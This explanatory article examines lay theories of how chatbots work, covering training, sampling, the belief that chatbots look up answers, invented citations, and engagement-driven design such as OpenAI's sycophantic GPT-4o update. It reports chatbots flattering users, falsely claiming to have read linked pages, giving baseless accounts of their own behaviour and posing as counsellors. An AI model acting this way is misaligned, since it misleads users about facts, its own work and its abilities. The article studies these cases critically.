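# Lay theories of why chatbots behave as they do, and how accurate they are

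## What is a folk theory of a chatbot, and what would an accurate one say?

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to give probabilities for what comes next. Most people who use chatbots have never studied how they work but still come up with explanations for their behaviour, which researchers call folk theories.

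When a chatbot calls a mediocre business idea brilliant, users may explain the praise differently. One thinks the company designed it to keep her using it. Another thinks it is mirroring his excitement. A third supposes it remembers what she likes to hear, and a fourth believes the praise is sincere. They will probably do different things next. The user who suspects mirroring may ask again in a neutral tone, while the one who believes the praise may register a company.

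*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, where many users attributed the chatbot's flattery to a deliberate business decision, while others blamed the training process or users themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design, some participants saw flattering replies as attempts to persuade them, while others insisted that the model was merely predicting text. Experience also seems to affect how people explain a chatbot's behavior. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites earlier research that found that heavy users and people with a computing background treat a nonsensical reply as an error and carry on, whereas novices see the chatbot as acting on its own and find it uncanny.

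### Where the terms come from

Kempton's *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986) gives a definition of folk theory that is still useful. Such a theory is "folk" because a social group shares it and people acquire it from everyday experience or from one another, and it is a theory because it uses abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with those that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments.

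A mental model is a person's inner picture of a system's parts and workings, which they use to predict what the system will do. UX Magazine traces the idea to a 1943 book by K.J.W. Craik and says it drew little attention again until the 1980s. Two books called *Mental Models* were published in 1983. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie describe Philip Johnson-Laird's as fairly general and the collection by Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens as covering particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects.

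One chapter of that collection, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), reports that people using pocket calculators pressed the clear button several times, even on machines that did not need clearing. They explained, for example, that a press sometimes fails to register. The habit took almost no effort and worked on every calculator. Norman concluded that mental models are usually technically inaccurate but must still be functional. One person can also hold models that contradict each other. Gentner (2002), in *Mental Models, Psychology of*, describes novices who explain a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle evaporating another way, without noticing any connection.

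The terms "folk theory" and "mental model" overlap, though Gentner treats mental models as more specific. Here, "folk theory" means the explanation a person gives and acts on, and "mental model" means their picture of the underlying machinery.

Social media researchers took up folk theories because algorithms had begun to choose what people saw. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, noted that users are often unaware of such algorithms. *First I "like" it, then I hide it* later identified ten folk theories of how the News Feed selects posts, from interviews with 40 Facebook users. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter from 3,375 people and grouped the metaphors statistically in later samples.

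DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 from around one American university for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). The researchers value usefulness over correctness, so they consider a folk theory good enough for its users if it helps them reach their goals. This generous standard suits someone deciding when to post a photo, but is less suitable for someone asking a chatbot about a lump they have found or a lawsuit they face, because chatbot users often cannot see whether they reached their goal.

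The psychologist Zhicheng Lin has applied the term "folk theory" to chatbots. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not how sophisticated the speaker is. "Stochastic parrots", for example, began as shorthand for a detailed scholarly critique of LLMs. It became a folk theory once people, including researchers, repeated it as a full account of what these systems are.

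### How a reply comes about

Judging a folk theory's accuracy requires a factual account to compare it with. A good starting point is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

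Every model begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into words and pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model, to make that token more likely. The penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. This is 0.69 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if *p* is one in a hundred. After training on a very large body of text, the model can continue almost any passage plausibly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists three sources of text: the public internet, material from partner companies, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

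A pretrained model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals and updates the weights to make the higher-rated kind more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

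The weight given to each of these signals matters as much as which signals are used. OpenAI gives no formula, but a weighted sum with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for being liked, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and being liked carries 20%, the candid reply wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If correctness carries only 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.74 to 0.60. Developers can therefore produce a flattering chatbot without intending to. Training on ratings from people, or from a model of their preferences, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preference data favour agreement in some places, but not uniformly.

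Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automatic evaluations, has experts try it, and then runs an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version so that the company can compare ratings and usage patterns.

The 2025 post is old for this field, so it needs checking against a newer source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, confirms the general order of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. It adds that reinforcement learning now teaches models to produce a long chain of thought, or working text, before they answer, a step the 2025 post leaves out. Its short section on training lists no reward signals, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the 2025 mix still applies. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) describes a similar process of pretraining and then post-training towards the values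 in a document the company calls Claude's constitution, partly by having crowd workers choose between answers.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people chat, but the input text changes with each message. The product assembles this text, starting with the system prompt, a set of instructions from the company or developer. The system prompt can alter a chatbot's manner without retraining. When the flattering update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and only began restoring the older model on the Monday. The conversation so far comes after the system prompt. The product may also insert product memory, meaning notes or past chats that it stores outside the model. All of this has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

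Users easily mistake a change in the input for a change in the model. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research on the inner workings of models for non-experts, includes a quiz question about what happens when a prompt contains three labelled examples. The correct answer is that the examples become part of the input and do not change the weights. One wrong answer is that the weights change permanently for every future user.

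Some products also give the model tools. Its output can then be a search query or a command to another program, and the result goes back into the context window before the model continues.

The model then generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it returns probabilities for the next token, and a sampling rule picks one. Suppose the reply so far is "Your idea is", and the model gives "solid" 60%, "brilliant" 30% and "risky" 10%. Sampling with those probabilities yields "brilliant" three times in ten. A setting called temperature (*T*) sharpens or flattens the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. A rule that always picks the most likely token would never produce "brilliant" here. Filters outside the model may still check the result, so the reply that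 reaches the user is the product of a whole system.

A chatbot generates a stated level of confidence in the same way as the rest of its text. *PatchLens* gives the example of the "99%" in "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin". Users also can't get a reliable account of how a chatbot works by asking it to explain itself. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) examines an exchange in which ChatGPT heavily praised the work of a writer named Guinzburg. When she grew suspicious, it produced explanations of its own behaviour that had no basis in fact.

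### Lin's four distinctions

Lin condenses this process into four distinctions and argues that common misconceptions about LLMs come from blurring them.

An accurate folk theory would separate the training objective from the deployed system. "It's just autocomplete" is a fair description of pretraining but a poor guide to a product with post-training, tools and a system prompt. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. One model can also be used in several products. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released in 2026, as the same underlying model.

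An accurate theory would also distinguish between the learned distribution and a single sample from it. A screenshot of a chatbot calling a sock subscription brilliant shows one sample. Finding out what the system tends to say requires asking many times, varying the wording and noting the settings. Lin uses this distinction to argue against the idea that LLMs can only produce the average of the internet. He argues that bland output usually results from product choices, such as a low temperature and a cautious system prompt.

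Lin also divides "memory" into what the weights encode (a lossy compression of the training data), the text now in the context window, and whatever the product stores outside the model and inserts later. A person who thinks "it remembers what I like" could be noticing any of them. The chatbot's start-up clichés may come from the weights, its enthusiastic tone from the excited message two lines up, and its use of the person's name from a stored note.

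The last distinction, between competence and agency, applies to the user who thinks the chatbot means what it says. We can assess how well a system judges business plans without settling whether it has beliefs or wishes about them. People blur this distinction in everyday language, and so do companies. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its own faulty update "aimed to please the user". Lin would reserve such words for carefully specified functional roles. He is less careful when he states flatly that current systems lack human-like understanding, intentions and consciousness, since he then concludes that his framework does not settle whether they understand or have agency. The second claim is safer, and the distinction doesn't depend on the first.

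The four distinctions do not cover motive. "They built it to hook me" is a theory about a company's aims and income. Testing it requires evidence of what the company measured, rewarded and sold, because knowing how weights and context windows work cannot confirm or refute it.

### Three tests of accuracy

A theory passes the mechanism test if the thing it names exists. For example, if someone says that a chatbot stores personal details and uses them later, there must be a store and a way for those details to get from it into the context window. Company documents count as evidence, though companies choose what to publish. Experiments and internal records can fill some of the gaps.

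The scope test checks which products and versions a theory fits. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) often assumed that a chatbot searches databases or rephrases online sources. This is right when the chatbot is using a search tool but wrong when the model answers from its weights alone. Two people describing "ChatGPT" may also be describing different systems. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users of ChatGPT a new default model and Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding product, Codex, stayed on July's versions. With GPT-5, OpenAI switched users to a smaller model when they hit a usage limit.

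A theory passes the prediction test if it leads people to expect what the chatbot will do. The test can distinguish between theories only where their predictions differ. All four explanations of the "brilliant" business idea fit the praise. But if the chatbot mirrors its user, it should be less enthusiastic when the user presents the same plan sceptically. If it draws on stored notes, the praise should weaken in a chat with the product's memory switched off.

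A theory can get the mechanism wrong and still make correct predictions, as Kempton's study of thermostats shows. He estimated that between a quarter and a half of Americans held at least part of a "valve theory", on which the dial works like a gas pedal and a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. In fact, the furnace runs at one rate, and the thermostat switches it on and off. Yet the valve theory correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel, though the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its shell. One woman told Kempton that her husband, who understood how the thermostat worked, was sure that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning. He was wrong because his theory left out heat loss.

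The valve theory is well known, but the evidence that it drives behaviour is limited. Kempton had recordings of thermostat settings from 26 houses but could not interview the occupants, so he inferred their theories from how they turned the dial. Later accounts also differ from his on fuel use. Gentner says constant adjustment uses far more fuel, whereas Kempton thought it need not use more if people remembered to turn the dial back down.

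The valve theory also leads to some wrong predictions. Setting the dial to 85 does not bring the air in a cold room to 68 any sooner, although Kempton points out that a chilled person may feel comfortable earlier if the air overshoots. So we have to judge a theory's predictions individually. Someone who misunderstands how a chatbot works may correctly expect it to praise a bad plan but be wrong about what would make it stop.

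## Do people think a chatbot looks up its answers?

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most common answer, chosen by 45%, was that it is "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 28% said that it uses learned patterns to guess which words should come next, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each reply. These figures come from the blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026), which analysed the full public dataset. Searchlight's own write-up focused on attitudes to AI.

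The post counts only the next-word answer as correct, so 72% of respondents got the question wrong. Regular users did no better, with 27% picking the next-word answer and 44% the database. Most respondents knew what chatbots are for, since 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text.

### How much weight the 45% can bear

The four shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no way to say that they didn't know. Yet 42% of them had never used a chatbot, and many must have answered a question they had never considered. The 6% who chose the hidden human allow a rough estimate of how many people guessed. If nobody really believes in the hidden human, and guesses were spread evenly over the four options, then 24% of the sample guessed. Among the rest, the database's share is 39 out of 76, or 51%, against 29% for the next-word answer. Random guessing therefore can't explain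 the database's lead. Less random guessing might, because people who don't know tend to choose whatever sounds sensible, and a database sounds like something a computer would have.

The wording is a bigger problem. It gave no option to people who think that ChatGPT googles the question, and they would probably have chosen the database option instead. So the 45% may well combine people who wrongly believe that the chatbot contains a store of finished answers with people who believe that it searches the web, which it often does.

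Searchlight also asked how AI systems learn to write. 39% said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Since only 28% chose the next-word account of how the systems answer, at least 11% of the sample combined the right account of training with a wrong account of answering. It is easy to conclude that a system that read the internet also stored it and now looks up answers in it.

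### What people say and do without a list of options

For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI, without offering a list of answers. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%, while only 3% named search engines. But the question didn't ask how AI works, so someone who answered "ChatGPT" may still believe that ChatGPT looks things up.

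Some people who use chatbots for coursework also think the answers come from a database. *GenAI-101* (Rismanchian, Babar and Doroudi, 2025) surveyed 568 American undergraduates in spring 2024, about 60% of whom used chatbots daily or weekly. The students answered 14 multiple-choice questions about how the technology works and rated how likely a chatbot was to succeed at 17 tasks. The study then sorted them into three groups by the similarity of their answers. In one group, which made up 28% of the sample, the most common answer on programming was that language models "search their database to find the best code that matches a problem". Because this was only the group's most common answer, the share of all students who chose it may not be exactly 28%.

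Students in this group did not think of chatbots purely as databases, though. When asked why a language model gets a multiplication wrong, they typically answered that it works through the calculation step by step, like a person, and may make a mistake along the way. Rismanchian and colleagues scored this as a misconception, which was fair for the chatbots of early 2024 but is less fair now that developers train models to write out their working before they answer.

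Of the students who mainly used ChatGPT with the free GPT-3.5 model, 44% thought it likely to know who had won the 2024 Super Bowl. They were wrong, because that version had no internet access and its training data ended in 2023. The same expectation would be reasonable for a chatbot with a search tool.

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by looking things up. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India for *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a study for the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI). All of them used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. They shared their screens for an hour and talked through what they were doing. According to CNTI's *About This Study*, this method shows the range of people's experiences but not how common each one is.

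One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information people have stored. Others thought that chatbots collect data from "sources like Google and YouTube". According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees had no clear vocabulary for the process and used words like "reading" and "thinking". They often assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so its answer must match them. One interviewee wondered aloud where the chatbot got its information and concluded, "I don't know…", but Searchlight's question would have counted that person as holding one theory or another.

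Programmers' requests show what people expect of a chatbot when no researcher is questioning them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot's published code gave the model no tools, so it could not open a web page or run a program. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code for misconceptions, then read the likely cases themselves.

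In 450 conversations, the user assumed at least once that the chatbot had an ability it lacked. The most common by far was internet access, which users assumed in 221 conversations, typically by pasting a link to documentation and telling the chatbot to read it. Users treated the chatbot as a calculator in 85 conversations, expected it to run code in 84, and wanted an image or other non-text output in 62. Other assumptions, such as that it could recall an earlier chat, accounted for 26 in total.

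The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, but this percentage doesn't estimate how many programmers held a mistaken theory. Some users may have been testing what the chatbot could do, and anyone who thought it looked up answers in a database but never pasted a link would not have been counted. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call their cases potential misconceptions.

The chatbot's replies did little to correct these users. It explicitly said that it could not do something in only about a quarter of the conversations about internet access. In one of the others, it responded to a documentation link with "key points from the linked website", though it had never opened the site. A user who asks for a summary of a page and gets one has good reason to believe that the chatbot read it.

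### Is there a store of answers inside the model?

Lin describes what pretraining produces as an approximation of how language continues in any given context, "not a table of canned completions." A table could not cover every context, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> possible sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of which have never occurred. The model can still compute probabilities for what follows each one.

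*PatchLens* lets non-experts watch a model produce a fact. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". The user then runs a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower and copies the numbers the model computed partway through for the word "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run. The model now predicts "Paris", although the Colosseum is still in the prompt. So the model works out the city from intermediate results as it processes the sentence, and changing those results changes the answer.

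One could reasonably call this a kind of lookup, since the connection between the Eiffel Tower and Paris must be somewhere in the weights. But the model has no record with a source attached, and no empty slot to show that it has nothing on the subject. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle about AI, makes a similar point on a teaching card, which states that the model has no way to "find back" an answer once training is over. For someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, the lack of a source or a "not found" result matters more than whether the process counts as a lookup.

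Models do sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. The probability of generating a particular passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct next token a 90% chance, it will reproduce a 100-token passage about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per token, it will do so 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The probabilities can get that high for text that recurs very often in the training data, such as a famous poem or a standard software licence, but they are far lower for most text.

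So the lookup theory describes an extreme case of prediction fairly well. Lin warns against generalising from that case and gives academic publishers as an example of those who do. SAGE, for instance, cautions authors in its policy that language models could reproduce chunks of existing sources without citation. Models can do this, but Lin argues that emphasising copying reinforces the idea that they work like lookup tables and distracts from a more common problem, uncredited paraphrase.

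### How web search made the theory partly true

A chatbot with a search tool does look things up, and so does the AI that writes answers in search engines. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran 24,000 queries in 243 countries and found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. In a survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 65% of American adults said they come across such summaries at least sometimes. Many of the people who chose "database" in Searchlight's survey had probably seen an AI answer above a list of search results.

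Programming tools changed in the same way. OpenAI gave GPT-4 a Python interpreter in 2023, at first as an option for paying subscribers and later as a default. Asking a chatbot to "run this code and tell me if it works" could therefore be a mistake in one product and sensible in another with a nearly identical chat window. By the scope test, the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers is accurate for only some replies.

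Even when a chatbot does search, it does not retrieve an "exact answer". The search returns pages, and the model generates a reply using them as input. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* warns that the reply may not match what the search found. Its quality also depends on which pages the search returns and how the user words the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news, in which accuracy differed substantially between regions and fell sharply when prompts were imperfect. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a database would not expect an imperfect prompt to reduce accuracy so much.

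### What "it only predicts the next word" gets wrong

The answer that the Searchlight analysis marks as correct fits both pretraining and how a chatbot produces a reply. The problem is that many people who repeat this theory add the word "only" and a conclusion about what chatbots cannot do. An engineering student quoted in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) wrote that language models "are trained to predict the data instead of thinking logical". CNTI also corrects its interviewees by stating that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not from reasoning.

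We can't judge a chatbot's answer by the fact that it is produced one word at a time, since a mathematician dictating a proof does the same. The answer's quality depends on how the model's word probabilities were formed. Post-training rewards correct answers, among other things, so the most likely next word is no longer simply the one that people on the internet would most often write.

The product can also do more than a single prediction can. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini language models, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method mathematicians had used since Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, ordinary software runs the program and scores the result, and the most promising versions go back into the prompt for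 another round. AI systems have since proved much harder theorems.

The matrix result counts against both theories in their simple forms. No database could have contained the 48-multiplication method, because nobody had found it, and a system that only repeated the most familiar text would have returned Strassen's method. Yet the language model still produced each of its contributions by predicting one token after another. Lin argues more generally that such a loop can act as a controller that makes decisions, even though each call to the model only predicts tokens. A user who dismisses a chatbot as autocomplete is roughly right about the mechanism but will underestimate what the system can do.

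### Wrong answers and invented citations

The two theories differ most clearly in how they explain mistakes. If a chatbot looks up its answers, a wrong answer means the database has an error or a gap. Invented citations are then very hard to explain, because a paper that nobody wrote would not be there to look up.

In Shoufan and Esmaeil's study of 63 seniors on a computer engineering course in autumn 2025, nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about specific faults concerned wrong or non-existent sources. Some students thought the chatbot searches a database and makes up an answer when it can't find one there. One wrote that models check their dataset for the closest piece of data and answer from that. Others explained the errors by statistical prediction instead of retrieval.

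Although flawed, the repaired theory correctly predicts that chatbots fabricate more on obscure subjects. A programmer who used it would have anticipated two cases in O'Brien and colleagues' conversations. When asked for code to analyse the well-known Titanic dataset, the chatbot used the right column names without opening the file, presumably because the dataset appears so often in training text. When asked to do the same for a little-known weather dataset, it invented columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour". After the program crashed, the chatbot told the user to check that those columns existed.

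The repaired theory fails on subjects that the training data cover well. It implies that a complete enough database would end invented answers, but Shoufan and Esmaeil cite work by Kalai and colleagues showing that models can make factual errors even about well-represented information, partly because of how they generate text. The theory also does not explain why the same question can produce different answers when asked again, as one would expect if the model samples each token from a set of probabilities.

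Next-word prediction explains invented citations without extra assumptions. References have a very regular form, so a model can easily produce a plausible author, title, journal and year. Suppose, for illustration, that a reference has five parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. All five will be right in only 33% of references (0.8<sup>5</sup>). The other two thirds will look just as convincing but contain at least one false detail. The same multiplication makes word-for-word copying rare, but in a reference the reader needs every part to be exact.

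Someone who holds this theory will rightly distrust a reference that a model has written from its weights alone. But they may also suspect a chatbot that is using a search tool of inventing its references. The links in such a reply can come straight from the search results and lead to real pages, so the user has to check whether each page supports the sentence beside its link, not just whether the page exists.

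## Are chatbots trained to keep people talking?

Chatbots often end an answer by offering more help or asking a question. A user who already has what she needs may conclude that the company wants to keep her talking.

### Who believes it

*The Siren Song of LLMs* reports interviews with 34 people aged 18 to 29 who had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. Each read 11 short scenarios with two replies to the same request, one neutral and one containing a manipulative technique. The interviewers did not mention this difference but asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. When a chatbot recommended Amazon products that nobody had asked for, 31 participants objected. Far fewer noticed the techniques that a company might use to prolong an ordinary chat. A needlessly long answer to a simple coding question was picked out by 19 participants, and excessive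 flattery by 17.

Some participants did connect the chatbots' behaviour with engagement, meaning how much people use a product. One said that a chatbot that agreed with everything was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". But participants did not always blame the company. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supplied dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six held the user responsible for being taken in by flattery.

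These numbers come from a small group of young people, many of them students of computing or design. The procedure may also have encouraged suspicion, because when a participant found nothing manipulative in a scenario, the interviewer explained the technique before continuing.

Surveys reach more people but have asked less precise questions. In May 2026, Rainie and Husser asked 1,000 American adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes whether it ever seems to behave in certain ways (*The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026). Of these, 27% said that it seems to want to keep them talking, 35% said that it agrees with them too much, and 38% chose nothing on the list. Someone who chose the first answer may suspect the company or think that the chatbot enjoys the conversation.

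In a CBS News poll of 2,064 American adults (2026), 78% thought that AI companies encourage the use of AI to give themselves more power, 78% to replace workers, 71% to advance science and medicine, and 68% to make tasks easier. Keeping people hooked was not among the options. No representative survey appears to have asked directly whether companies train chatbots to prolong conversations, so we don't know how common the belief is. It also appears in research, where the paper *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) states as a fact that chatbots are "programmed to optimize engagement".

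People who say this could mean any of four things:

- Training rewards the chatbot for time spent.
- Companies choose between versions partly by whether users come back.
- Training on users' approval makes people use the chatbot more, whether or not anyone planned it.
- The company earns more when people use the chatbot more.

Each of these can be true without the others.

### Does training reward time spent?

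At least one company has published a method for doing almost exactly this. Chai is an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), the app's developers, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, describe how they made its conversations longer. They started with GPT-J, an openly available language model, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. They then trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user in the conversation.

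The training examples came from the app's records. A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. With *K* = 1, any reply the user answered counted as engaging. When the chatbot was in use, it wrote several candidate replies (four in the early tests), and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. In A/B tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention, the share of users who later came back, by more than 30%.

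The app used the scores only to choose among the chatbot's replies, not to change its weights, so strictly speaking it did not train the chatbot to keep people talking. Choosing among replies can still change a chatbot's behaviour considerably. Suppose one in five of its replies ends on a cliffhanger and the scoring model always rates those highest. With four candidates, the user will see a cliffhanger 59% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>4</sup>). A Chai user who said "it's trained to hook me" would have been right about the behaviour but slightly wrong about the mechanism. Irvine and colleagues planned to use the scores to train the chatbot itself next.

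More recent systems do use user behaviour in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a method for improving chat models that are already in public use. An engagement figure such as a count of return visits doesn't show which way to adjust a model's weights, so the developers built models that predict users' behaviour from real conversations and added those predictions to the reward. Most of the reward still comes from a model that predicts which replies people prefer, because the behavioural data are noisy.

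Ash, a support chatbot described in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), is also trained partly to increase return visits. Its developers combine retention with signals of users' welfare, which are meant to limit how the chatbot can raise retention. Measuring whether users' depression improves would require repeated questionnaires that many people would not fill in, whereas the software logs return visits automatically. So even developers who care about welfare have a practical reason to reward return visits.

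There is no comparable evidence for ChatGPT. OpenAI has not named time spent among its reward signals, though its list ends with "and so on". OpenAI states in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," but outsiders cannot check this.

The claim is therefore right about some companion and support apps but unsupported for the chatbot most people have in mind. Even among Rainie and Husser's respondents, who all use AI for social or emotional purposes, 54% used ChatGPT most and only 1% used Character.AI, a companion app, most.

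### Do companies choose versions by whether users come back?

Even if a company doesn't train a chatbot to increase the time people spend talking to it, it can end up with one that people find hard to leave by building several versions and releasing the one that brings people back most often. The best-documented example is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more flattering. OpenAI published its own explanation, and *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

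Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT at OpenAI, told the reporters that his decision in early 2023 to track usage was controversial because colleagues did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at the company.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

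Engineers made many candidate versions and put the best few through A/B tests. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and said it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

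The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

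OpenAI trusted the A/B tests and finished releasing HH on Friday, 25 April. Users complained immediately. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Within days the company withdrew HH and restored the version from late March, but that version also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the late March version was one of them.

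GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

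There is good evidence that OpenAI had seen data on return rates when it chose HH, but less evidence of how much the data influenced the choice. Users also said they preferred HH, and OpenAI says it released HH because of positive signals from the people who tried it.

OpenAI has been fairly open about watching return visits. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published between the HH episode and the Code Orange, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it said it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

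All of this is consistent with the 5% goal. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for three hours every Sunday counts as a daily active user on one day a week, while someone who asks a quick question every morning counts on all seven. A company could raise its daily numbers even as conversations got shorter. A user who thinks ChatGPT is trying to prolong a conversation may be wrong, but OpenAI does want her to come back the next day.

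OpenAI's reason for counting return visits is weaker. HH brought more people back, but within days the company judged it worse than the version it had replaced. An A/B test can detect a small change in return rates without showing what caused it. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 users come back the next day with the old version, and 5,200 of another 10,000 come back with the new one. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the extra 200 may have come back for better answers or for compliments.

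Heavy use is not a reliable sign of benefit either. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may turn to it more.

### Does training on approval make people use a chatbot more?

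A company may reward answers that users like, get a more flattering chatbot as a result, and only then find that people use it more. Someone who thinks the company made the chatbot flattering to increase engagement may therefore have the order of events wrong. HH fits this sequence well. When OpenAI's teams looked for the cause of its flattery, they found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

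On this account, the Reddit users who blamed ChatGPT's flattery on its training were closer to the truth than those who blamed a deliberate business decision. The second group were also partly right, because OpenAI decided to release HH after its own testers had raised doubts.

However, the A/B test can show only that the whole package of changes in HH brought people back, so it does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The reaction to GPT-5 is equally hard to interpret. A less validating chatbot may have put users off, but OpenAI was also losing ground to competitors.

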